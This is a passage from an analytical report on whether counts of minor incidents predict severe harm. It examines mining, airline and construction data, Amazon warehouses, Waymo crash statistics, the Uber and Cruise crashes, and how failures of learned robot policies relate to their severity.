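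Two classes still predict deaths in the combined model. One is permanently disabling injuries, but these are already severe, so their link to deaths doesn't help an operator whose robots have caused only bruises. The other is events without injury, which correspond to near misses, at 2% per event. Mines that went on to have a death had nearly seven times the rate of these events (1.21 against 0.18 per 200,000 hours), a far wider gap than for any class of injury. About three quarters of these events were falls of rock from a roof or a working face. Yorio and Moore suggest they could easily have killed someone under slightly different circumstances.

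Only underground mines have roofs that can fall, and 46% of the mines in the data were sand and gravel operations, which mostly work in the open. The combined model controls for hours but not for the type of mine, so some of the predictive power of near misses may also come from identifying underground mines, which an inspector could do from a list of mines without near-miss data.

#### Does the pyramid appear?

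An injury without lost days predicts deaths better than one with lost days (odds ratios of 1.19 and 1.10), although the pyramid implies that the odds ratios should rise steadily with severity. When Yorio and Moore regrouped the mines by the total number of days their workers lost in a year, the odds of a death the next year rose with the number of days lost. Compared with mines that lost no days, the odds were 2.55 times as high at mines that lost 1 to 16 days, 6.30 times at 17 to 100 days, and 17.34 times above 100 days. After controlling for hours, these figures were 0.95, 1.75 and 2.69.

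They chose these cut-offs after trying many groupings on the same data, so the progression is partly a result of that search. They acknowledge that there is minimal evidence for a triangle in mining when they use the regulator's own categories, and that finding stronger evidence takes "some modest data manipulation".

Yorio and Moore also calculate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury, and *Heinrich Revisited* repeats this. The number seems to come from dividing 6.63 by 0.08. But odds ratios multiply, and $1.08^{25}$ is above 6.63, so the correct figure is about 25. In the combined model it is about 16. Any of these three numbers could be mistaken for a severity ratio for mines, but none of them is the number of near misses per death.

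#### Would fewer minor accidents mean fewer deaths?

Yorio and Moore reject a fixed ratio between minor incidents and deaths, but they expect cutting minor incidents to bring "a decline of an unknown proportion" in deaths. *Heinrich Revisited*, which presents the same data to the mining industry, argues that even if minor incidents and deaths have different causes, managers who work to reduce one may improve training, awareness and safety culture, and thereby reduce the other.

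Reducing minor incidents may also reduce deaths, but the data don't show this. Yorio and Moore's model mostly compares mines with one another, and a mine with many incidents may be dangerous because of its rock, its age or its owner. Better gloves could halve the number of cut fingers without making the rock any safer. To learn whether deaths would fall, researchers would need to compare mines whose managers reduced minor incidents with similar mines whose managers didn't, and follow both over time. The effects also vanished when Yorio and Moore tried gaps shorter than a year between incidents and deaths, because almost every mine had zero of both in any given month.

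The mining data justify ranking workplaces by minor incidents, and *Heinrich Revisited* recommends that companies do this to decide which of their mines need help first.

### Airlines and construction companies

Airlines give the opposite result. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major American airlines' rates of non-fatal events with the risk that a passenger would die. Their measure of death risk is

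$$Q = \frac{V}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of flights and $V$ adds up the proportion of passengers killed on each flight. A crash that kills everyone adds 1 to $V$, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. $Q$ is then the chance of dying on a flight picked at random.

From January 1990 to March 1996, airlines with more non-fatal events tended to be less dangerous, and this negative correlation held for every type of event.

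| Non-fatal events per 100,000 departures | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Barnett (1997), in *Up Where We Belong?*, had already presented the same correlations and remarked that removing minor events makes the indicator worse, even though serious accidents seem closer to fatal ones. Barnett and Wang conclude that data on non-fatal events do not help measure an airline's current safety, although safety professionals should still learn from every event.

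The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The seven largest long-established domestic airlines and their defunct rivals had only 15 fatal accidents from 1987 to 1996. USAir had more than half of the total in $V$, but even if all the airlines had been equally safe, the unluckiest one would have had a share that large about 11% of the time. USAir's death risk was five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the previous one. Barnett and Wang therefore find no statistically significant difference in death risk between the airlines. If the differences are mostly luck, no indicator could have predicted them. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would also have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant.

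Their figures over time are stronger evidence against a fixed ratio. Major American domestic airlines reported twice as many incidents and accidents per flight in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, while passengers' risk of death fell by two thirds. The risk of death per reported event therefore fell about sixfold. More complete reporting may explain part of this, but either way the rate of reported events was a misleading guide to the trend in passengers' risk of death.

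In construction, the minor injury counts are themselves noisy. American companies usually judge their safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed about 15 years of monthly counts from ten construction companies. They found no association between a company's TRIR and its deaths. They also found TRIR to be 96 to 98% random, meaning that their best model could predict it only 2 to 4% of the time, and past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with more than 100 months of data.

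The reported total of 3.26 trillion worker-hours can't be right, because it would mean that ten companies employed more than 100 million full-time workers between them. The true figure was probably 3.26 billion, or about 11,000 workers per company.

The noise doesn't depend on that total. A company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but Hallowell and colleagues calculate a 95% interval of 0.18 to 5.66. Narrowing that interval to between 0.95 and 1.05 would take about 300 million hours. The same arithmetic applies to robots. Suppose a fleet of 500 robots bruises ten people one year and five the next. Two years with the same underlying risk would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time.

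The data from Hallowell and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons, because the randomness they found would also hide a real link. If only 4% of the variation in the recordable rate is real, even a perfect relationship between the underlying injury risk and deaths would produce a correlation of at most 0.2. Deaths are rarer than injuries, so their rate is even noisier, which would lower the correlation further.

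The mining and construction results don't contradict each other much. Yorio and Moore compared thousands of mines that differ enormously in size and danger, and differences that large are visible despite the noise. Hallowell and colleagues looked at changes in a few companies' rates, and from month to month those changes are mostly noise. A manufacturer watching its own fleet is in the same position as the construction companies, while a regulator with records from several hundred warehouses that use robots is closer to the position of Yorio and Moore.

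### Do minor and fatal accidents have the same causes?

Correlations alone can't confirm or refute the common-cause hypothesis. Researchers have tested it by classifying the causes of near misses and of accidents and comparing the two patterns.

The best support for the hypothesis comes from railways. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, used Dutch records of trains that passed a red signal and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. Wright and van der Schaaf (2005), in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry*, made the same comparison for one British railway company. Yorio and Moore cite the British work as evidence that accidents of different severity have consistent causes, and Saloniemi and Oksanen's 1998 paper on Finnish construction as evidence that their causes are distinct.

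Missed red signals are about as favourable a test as the hypothesis could get. The driver makes the same mistake whether or not another train is on the track ahead, and usually has no influence over where that train is, so a near miss and a collision are the same until the last few seconds. The result tells us little about a workplace where sprains come from lifting and deaths come from vehicles.

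Mines are that kind of workplace. *Heinrich Revisited* lists the ten most common causes in each severity class, and the table below shows five of them as a share of each class. Powered haulage covers equipment such as trucks and conveyors.

| Cause | Deaths | Permanent disabilities | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Other reportable injuries | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage | 28.9% | 14.9% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
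| Machinery | 18.8% | 23.9% | 11.3% | 15.5% | under 0.3% |
| Slip or fall | 9.8% | 3.0% | 24.7% | 11.6% | under 0.3% |
| Roof fall | 8.8% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | at most 1.3% | 46.3% | 33.7% | 34.6% | under 0.3% |

Haulage causes more deaths than anything else, but it accounts for a smaller share of injuries at each lower level of severity. Handling material, such as lifting or moving a heavy object, causes about a third of the ordinary injuries and almost no deaths. Haulage caused about one death for every 57 injuries without permanent disability, while handling material caused at most one for every 5,000. A mine that halved its material-handling injuries would cut its total injuries by about a sixth but could expect to prevent almost no deaths.

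The causes of near misses match the causes of deaths even less closely. Mines reported roughly 240 roof-fall near misses for each roof-fall death, but fewer than one haulage near miss for every two haulage deaths. This difference comes from the reporting rules, not from trucks having fewer close calls. The regulator requires mines to report unplanned roof falls that hurt nobody, but its list of reportable events doesn't include a truck narrowly missing a pedestrian. Most near misses in the mining data are therefore roof falls, which caused fewer than one in ten deaths.

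These figures are evidence against the common-cause hypothesis for mines as a whole, but it could still hold within a single hazard. A haul truck that hits a miner's foot may well do so for the same reasons that another truck kills someone. The categories are too coarse to check this, since "machinery" could include both a pinched finger and a worker dragged into a crusher.

### Energy and severity

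Some kinds of accident kill more often than others partly because they involve more energy. To injure someone badly, an object, a fall, an electric current or an explosion has to deliver more energy than the body can absorb. A 20 kg sack that falls one metre has about 200 joules when it lands, while a 90-tonne mining truck at 30 km/h has about 3 million. The sack can break a toe but is very unlikely to kill. The truck will probably kill anyone it runs over, however many lifting injuries the mine has had.

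Winge and Albrechtsen (2018) found this pattern in Norwegian construction, where the mix of accident types changed with severity. They attribute the differences to the type of work, the hazard, and the type and amount of energy. Many of the accidents they analysed happened because a physical barrier was missing. A missing guardrail is dangerous on every shift, but an injury count doesn't reflect it until somebody falls.

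Some safety researchers have therefore stopped trying to improve the injury count and started to measure dangerous energy directly. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes judging safety by how well a workplace controls its high-energy hazards. Their guide for company directors, *Safety in the Boardroom* (2025), advises shifting the focus towards eliminating serious injuries and deaths "rather than reducing minor incidents."

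Energy is a useful way to sort robot incidents too. A 10 kg section of robot arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second carries about 0.3 joules. At two metres per second it carries 20, or 64 times as much. A thousand slow bumps show that the arm sometimes touches people, but not how often it would do so at full speed, because they give no information about whether the speed limit ever fails. A fast swing that misses someone's head by a few centimetres is much more informative, although it hurts nobody. But a slow arm can also crush a hand against a table by continuing to push, and severity then depends on force and on whether the person can get free.

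The energy explanation also fits the robot records better than Heinrich's pyramid. Most of the American deaths involved contact with a robot moving under its own power, while many of the Ohio claims were for overexertion, where the worker supplied the energy.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, the vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, criticised BP's managers for taking the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe.

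Five years later, on 20 April 2010, gas escaped from a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. The rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. Executives from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on that record.

Personal injuries at such sites come mainly from slips, hand tools and lifting. Handrails and gloves prevent these injuries but do nothing to keep a tower from overfilling or gas from entering a well. A site can therefore have a low injury rate and a high risk of explosion.

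Two disasters chosen in hindsight can't show whether sites with high injury rates explode more often, and many refineries with low injury rates have never exploded. The two cases do show that a good injury record can't rule out a disaster, so it isn't proof of safety.

Near misses of the same kind preceded these disasters. The Chemical Safety Board found that the same refinery unit had released flammable material from its vent stack in eight serious incidents in the preceding years, and that the tower had overfilled during most earlier start-ups. On Deepwater Horizon, fluid had entered the same well six weeks before the explosion, and the crew took about half an hour to notice. Overfilling the tower had caused near misses for years, so it was not a severe-only cause, although it looked like one to anybody who counted only injuries.

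In the typical American robot death, the victim entered the robot's cell without cutting the power. Most people who do this presumably walk out unhurt, so a record of minor injuries such as bruised shoulders would miss these precursors. A sensor on the cell door would catch many of them by recording each entry with the power on.

### When minor accidents do predict deaths

Minor incidents are most useful for predicting deaths when only luck, for the most part, kept them from being fatal, as when a train passes a red signal and the track ahead happens to be empty. They have to involve the same hazard as the deaths and about as much energy. A single total for all minor incidents is therefore a poor predictor, even if each kind of incident predicts its own kind of death fairly well. In the mines, lifting injuries and slips would make up most of the total.

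The comparison has to adjust for exposure, because hours worked accounted for most of the raw effect in the mining data. It also needs enough data to distinguish real differences from chance. Comparing workplaces took thousands of mines and 13 years of data, and comparing periods within one construction company took more than eight years of monthly data.

Even when these conditions hold, the prediction applies to workplaces as they are, not to a robot that engineers keep changing. In the mines, at least, people did most of the work in every year of the data, so the mistakes behind both the minor and the fatal accidents were largely human.

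## Does the ratio of minor to severe harm change when a machine takes over?

Testing whether a severity ratio from human work still holds once a machine takes over requires records of both minor and severe harm, with and without the machine. Amazon's warehouses and Waymo's driverless taxis have such records. In the main study of the warehouses and in Waymo's data, the ratio with the machine differs from the human ratio by roughly a factor of three.

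### Amazon's warehouses

In a traditional Amazon fulfilment centre, workers walk to the shelves to collect goods, while in a robotic one, machines carry the shelves to workers, who stand at a station and pick out the items. A working paper by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared the two across more than 140 American warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. They found 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones in robotic centres, according to *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, from Greenwood's university, George Mason.

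In this study, a severe injury is one that makes a worker miss work, such as a broken bone or an injury from a bad fall. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, after which the worker often moves to lighter duties. Most injuries in both groups are probably much less serious than a death or a crushed hand, so the study can't show how the rates of such severe harm changed.

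Suppose a traditional centre has 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries in a year. A robotic centre of the same size would then have 60 severe injuries and 177 non-severe ones, or nearly three non-severe injuries for each severe one. A manager who applied the old one-to-one ratio would expect 177 severe injuries and conclude that robots had made them much more common, although they had fallen from 100 to 60.

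Severe and non-severe injuries moved in opposite directions because they mostly have different causes. The machines took over heavy lifting and long walks, which reduced workers' exposure to physical hazards. But workers at robotic centres also reported more repetitive work and much higher targets, in some cases two to three times as many items per hour. Non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day and the winter holidays. The injured people worked alongside robots, but few of the injuries seem to involve a robot hitting anyone.

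Part of the shift may come from how injuries are classified. A worker with a sore wrist might stay home for two weeks or spend them at a desk, depending on whether the manager has a desk job to offer. If robotic centres have more light work available, the same injury would count as severe in an old centre and non-severe in a new one. Classification could not easily explain a drop in broken bones, but those are only some of the missed-work injuries that the 40% covers.

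Other comparisons of the same company's warehouses give quite different results.

| Source | Years | Injuries compared | Rate at robotic sites relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran | 2016–2020 | Missed work | 40% lower |
| Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran | 2016–2020 | Sprains, strains and similar, without missed work | 77% higher |
| Reveal, an investigative newsroom | 2016–2019 | Time off work or restricted duties | More than 50% higher |
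| Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions | 2019 | Time off work or restricted duties | More than 54% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | Missed work | 18% lower |

Reveal's *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* (2020) used internal records from more than 150 fulfilment centres, and Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reports Reveal's finding on robots. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* gives the unions' figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites. Amazon published its own comparison in 2023 and said that all recordable injuries, which include those that caused missed work, were 15% lower at robotic sites.

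Reveal and the unions call an injury serious if the worker either missed work or went on restricted duties, so their category combines the severe and non-severe groups that Burtch and his colleagues separated. A 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in non-severe ones can produce a combined rise of about 50%, but only if roughly four fifths of the injuries at traditional centres were non-severe. If the share was lower, the sources disagree about the number of injuries as well as the definition, perhaps because they cover different sites and years or adjust differently for the size and age of the buildings. In Amazon's own figures, the two rates fell by nearly the same amount and the ratio hardly changed. The evidence that robots changed the ratio in warehouses therefore depends mostly on one working paper.

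### Waymo's taxis

Driverless cars are the best-measured learned machines that operate in public. Waymo runs taxis without a human driver in several American cities. It must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and it publishes a comparison with human drivers on its safety hub website. The June 2026 edition covers 271.3 million miles on ordinary streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

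The human benchmark is the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of those cities, based on police records. The rates in the table below are Waymo's, and the counts follow from the percentages and differences it publishes with them.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
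|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 |

"Serious" here means that police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. Incapacitating injuries include broken limbs that heal, so that category is broader than severe harm.

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. If the ratio had stayed the same, both would have fallen by 82%. Among human drivers, one injury crash in about 17.7 is serious. Applying this to Waymo's injury crashes gives

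$$183 \times \frac{58}{1{,}024} \approx 10.4$$

expected serious crashes, and there were three. Three events is a small number, so chance could account for some of the gap. If serious crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which excludes 10.4. A fleet that expected 10.4 serious crashes would see three or fewer less than 1% of the time.

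Waymo's airbag crashes also fell by 82%, and applying the human ratio to them predicts 10.6 serious crashes. An evaluator who checked injury crashes against airbag crashes would have found almost perfect agreement, even though both predictions were more than three times too high. In British road accidents, too, the ratio held at one level of severity but drifted at the next.

#### The crashes nobody reports

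The human figure of 1,024 is adjusted for minor crashes that drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes don't reach police records, so Waymo raised the human any-injury benchmark to include them. It did not adjust the benchmark for serious crashes.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, human drivers would have about 696 injury crashes for the same 58 serious ones, or 12 to one. At that ratio, Waymo would be expected to have 15 serious crashes, which widens the gap. But the comparison is less fair, because Waymo's count includes injury crashes that two human drivers might have settled between themselves.

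The error could also lie in the other direction. Waymo has to report any alleged injury, and its cars' sensors record every crash, so its records may include small injuries that even the corrected human figure misses. If police records caught 58% of human injury crashes instead of 68%, the prediction would fall to 8.8, at the edge of the interval. For the human ratio to predict exactly three serious crashes, police would have to miss four out of five injury crashes. Under-reporting could plausibly make the gap statistically uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

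Waymo's count of three may be too low as well. A Waymo crash counts as serious only if both the company's report and the police report list a serious injury or a death, whereas a human crash needs only the police report. If Waymo can't obtain the police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown". Three more serious crashes would change the result, since a fleet with an expected count of 10.4 would have six or fewer about 11% of the time.

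The data are Waymo's own, but outsiders can check much of the work. Waymo publishes the list of crashes behind each number, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers, mostly by its own staff. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in a Waymo post (2026) that the consistency of the results across cities supports the conclusions. The previous edition of Waymo's hub, which covered crashes through March 2026, already included the same three serious crashes and about 156 injury crashes. Over the next 51 million miles, the fleet had about 27 more injury crashes and no serious ones.

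Property damage is harder still to compare. Waymo says 41% of its reported collisions changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as one mile per hour, and most human drivers would never report a crash like that. The hub gives NHTSA's estimate of unreported damage-only crashes as 60% in one place and nearly 70% in another. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report every scratch, but the new threshold depends on the type of crash. Companies must still report damage below $1,000 if their car struck another vehicle, but not always if another vehicle struck theirs. Waymo (2025) concluded that no human benchmark has a matching rule and stopped publishing the comparison. Any severity ratio with damage-only crashes at its base would have changed in June 2025 even if the driving had not.

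#### Why the ratio shifted

Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. The table shows the largest groups of injury crashes in Waymo's data.

| Crash type | Human injury crashes (share of total) | Waymo injury crashes (share of total) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 (39%) | 15 (8%) | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 (17%) | 88 (48%) | 48% |
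| With a pedestrian | 93 (9%) | 7 (4%) | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 (7%) | 2 (1%) | 97% |
| Sideswipe or similar | 68 (7%) | 12 (7%) | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 (6%) | 9 (5%) | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 (5%) | 23 (13%) | 59% |

Intersection crashes have almost disappeared, but front-to-rear crashes have only halved and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can avoid running a red light but has little control over the driver behind it. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that 82 of the 186 crashes Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County so far that year happened while its car was stopped. More than 80% of the 186 caused no apparent injury.

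This would change the ratio if front-to-rear crashes are less likely to be severe than the crashes Waymo avoids, as the airbag figures suggest. Human drivers have about 34 airbag crashes for every 100 injury crashes in front-to-rear collisions, compared with 60 at intersections and 75 in single-vehicle crashes. Waymo doesn't publish serious crashes by type, and there are only three, too few for a breakdown to be of much use.

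Crash types probably aren't the whole explanation. Airbag crashes fell only as fast as injury crashes, when they should have fallen faster because the remaining crash types open fewer airbags. One possible reason is that in most of Waymo's airbag crashes, the airbag opened in somebody else's car. An airbag opened in the Waymo in only about 13 of the 80, compared with 288 of 437 for the human benchmark. Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty and never have anyone in the driver's seat, so fewer people are on board to be injured. The company argues that this can't explain the overall reduction, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, but it could affect the ratio between serious and minor injuries.

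Crashes of the same kind can also differ in severity. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* describes a truck hitting a Waymo that was stopped at a traffic light. According to Waymo, the truck was going more than 80 mph in a 35 mph zone. Police reported that one person had life-threatening injuries. A stopped taxi is just as passive in a fender bender, and the difference in severity comes almost entirely from the other vehicle's speed.

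The ratio probably varies with where a car drives, even if its software stays the same. Human drivers have about 17 injury crashes per serious one in San Francisco and Los Angeles but about 29 in Atlanta, even after Waymo's adjustment for where its cars drive. Waymo's figures also leave out freeways, because the company considers its mileage there too small for a comparison. A car at 65 mph has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 30, so a ratio measured on city streets would probably underestimate serious crashes on a freeway. The Los Angeles Times also reports that experts warn current data reflect limited operating conditions.

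So far, an evaluator who applied the human ratio to Waymo would have overestimated the risk of serious crashes by a factor of about three and a half. The error was in the safe direction because these cars happen to be best at avoiding the more dangerous types of crash, but nothing in the method guarantees this. An evaluator would underestimate the risk of serious harm from a machine that was good at avoiding minor collisions but bad at recognising a person lying on the road.

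### Uber and Cruise

Two other driverless programmes show how a record of minor crashes can miss the way in which a machine eventually hurts someone badly.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it did, it discarded the path it had tracked, so it didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

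The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were causing unnecessary hard manoeuvres. The human operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking at her phone.

In the eighteen months before Herzberg's death, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle struck the Uber in 33 of them, including 25 rear-end collisions. The Uber was the striking vehicle in only two. In one it hit a bent post sticking out of a bicycle lane, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator took over to avoid an oncoming car. Anyone who judged the programme by these incidents would have concluded that its main problem was other people's driving, and would have had no reason to expect the software to lose track of a pedestrian.

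The delay is also a clear example of a measure that reduces minor events but makes a severe one worse. Fewer false alarms mean fewer sudden stops, and presumably fewer rear-end collisions, but the delay also took away a second of braking when it was needed.

The technology news site The Information reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's programme, had emailed executives days before the fatal crash to complain that cars were being damaged nearly every other day. His email was a good reason to doubt the programme in general, and acting on it might have saved Herzberg, but an engineer could not have learned from it which fault to fix. The changing labels were probably visible in the car's logs long before March 2018, since people push bicycles across roads every day, but they cause no crash as long as the person stays out of the car's path.

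On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published its report in January 2024 together with an analysis by the engineering company Exponent. The two firms found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not recognised that a person was under the car.

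Pulling over after an ordinary bump is right because it clears the lane, so every minor crash in which a Cruise taxi did this would have looked like a success. The behaviour became dangerous only when somebody was under the car, and by then severe harm was already likely. This makes it close to a cause of severe harm only. Counting minor crashes, however carefully, could not have revealed the danger, but an engineer might have found it by asking what happens if the car has run someone over.

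In spring 2023, Cruise said its cars had less than half as many collisions as human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. When it recalled its software that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of such a crash by then was between 5% and 39%, so a clean record would have been weak evidence that the fault didn't exist.

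Some minor crashes may well have led Uber and Cruise to fix faults before those faults hurt anyone. The cases matter because both companies had crash data from hundreds of thousands of miles or more, far more exposure than most robot makers will have before their first sale. Why learned software fails in ways that its smaller errors don't reveal is a separate question from whether the counts show that it does.

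### Factory robots and humanoids

Nothing like Waymo's data exists for robot arms or warehouse vehicles. Since 2015, American employers under federal OSHA have had to report every work injury that leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54, which caused 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet.

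The number of harmless contacts for each severe one is probably different for a mobile robot that runs into a leg than for an arm that closes on a finger, which is a reason not to apply one ratio to both. We can't calculate either number from the reports, because employers don't report bruises to OSHA. Ohio's compensation claims include minor injuries, but they come from a different system with different rules.

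The available data don't give a reliable ratio even at the top of the pyramid, between severe accidents and deaths. Dividing OSHA's roughly ten accidents a year by Layne's 1.6 deaths a year gives about six severe accidents per death, but the true figure is probably higher because Layne counted deaths in the whole country, while employers report to federal OSHA in only about half of the states.

There is even less incident data on humanoid robots. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 hazardous events involving humanoids near people, drawn from 48 research papers, 15 reports on industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos. Two coders traced each event from normal operation to the hazard and noted the warning signs, such as a foot slipping or a grip starting to shake. They agreed closely on which signs were present (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).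 The most common events were a robot falling onto a person, with 18 cases, and an arm or torso striking someone, with 15.

The corpus is useful as a list of what can go wrong. Several of its twelve categories, such as a swinging leg hitting someone, have no equivalent in a robot bolted to the floor, and an engineer planning tests could work through them one by one. But Wen reports no injury severities, so the events can't be split into minor and severe, even though the categories range from a startled person to a robot collapsing on somebody. The corpus also has no record of exposure, and each category's share of the events probably depends on what people film and publish as much as on what humanoids do.

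Wen also proposes a formula for the probability of an accident from the warning signs observed so far:

$$P = \frac{1-e^{-cq}}{1+e^{-a(m-b)}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of kinds of warning sign in a short time window, and $q$ is how often they occur. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ control how quickly the estimate rises. With $a=1.6$, $b=2$ and $c=1.2$, a single foot slip gives a probability of 0.12. A slip followed by a sudden twist of the torso gives 0.46, and adding a sideways shift of the centre of mass gives 0.81.

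These numbers can't be read as conditional probabilities, because Wen counted a deviation as a warning sign only if a hazard followed. Every slip in the corpus therefore belongs to a sequence that went wrong. If a humanoid recovered from 999 of every 1,000 foot slips, the chance of an accident after one slip would be 0.1%, while the formula gives 12%. The same problem affects the finding that about 73% of the accidents had two or more warning signs overlapping within roughly a second. If most stumbles that end well also have overlapping signs, the 73% figure doesn't help identify the dangerous ones.

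Wen presents the formula as a simplified illustration whose parameters still need tuning for each robot and task. Wen tested it only in a simulated fall. Calculating a rate from the corpus would require data on the slips the robots recovered from and the hours they spent walking near people, which videos of accidents don't contain.

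## Do a learned policy's minor and catastrophic failures share causes?

A robot that drops a mug may later drop a pan of hot oil for the same reason, and then counting dropped mugs helps predict burns. But a robot may also carry out a dangerous instruction without dropping anything. The common-cause hypothesis held up well for trains that passed red signals but poorly for mines as a whole. For learned policies, the evidence is newer and comes mostly from simulation. Much of it concerns *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements.

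### The same failure in a more dangerous place

Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, write the impact of a robot's failure as

$$\text{impact} = \sum_{r}\sum_{e} P(e, r \mid F)\; S(e, r)$$

Here $F$ means that a failure has happened, $r$ is the robot's body, the object it carries or the contents of that object, and $e$ is a person or thing nearby. $P$ is the probability that $r$ harms $e$ after the failure, and $S$ is how bad that harm would be. Hot coffee and iced water are equally easy to spill, but the coffee has a higher $S$. The formula has no term for why the robot failed, so it describes the case in which severity depends only on the setting.

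Suppose a kitchen robot makes 100,000 lifts a year and loses its grip once in 2,000 lifts. It drops 50 objects a year. If one lift in 100 is a pan of hot oil, and someone is close enough to be severely burned during a tenth of those lifts, the robot severely burns somebody about once in 20 years. Gripper pads that halved the slips would halve both the broken mugs and the burns. The owner can estimate the slip rate fairly well from 50 drops a year, and can count how often the robot carries oil near people.

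The assumption that pans slip as often as mugs is weak, because a pan is heavier, hangs from one handle and may be greasy. If pans slip ten times as often, a burn would happen every two years on average, and data on mug slips would not reveal this. An engineer could measure how often pans slip by having the robot lift a greasy pan of cold water a few thousand times.

Perception errors can also cause both minor and severe harm. If the software fails to detect a person in dark clothes, a slow arm may nudge her shoulder, but a fast, heavy mobile base could break her leg. A 100 kg base moving at 1.5 metres per second carries about 360 times as much energy as a 10 kg arm section moving at 0.25 metres per second. The severity of an injury also depends on which body part is hit. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) used parts of pigs' feet as substitutes for human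 hands and fingers, and estimated the probability of cuts and of tendon or bone injuries. A robot that could tell a hand from a finger before a collision could in theory move up to eight times as fast, if skin impressions were an acceptable injury. Nudged shoulders help predict broken legs only if the arm and the base use the same perception software and see similar scenes.

A policy's failures also tend to repeat. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a real robot arm failed 11 of 19 attempts at a stove task, always at the lid, and 14 of 22 attempts with a cup, always from the same arrangement of objects. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that unstable grasps and repeated, fruitless motions persisted across several models on a small robot arm. Repeated minor failures are useful as warnings, because fixing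 the lid problem removes all 11 stove failures, but their count is less useful because it depends heavily on how often testers use the awkward cup arrangement.

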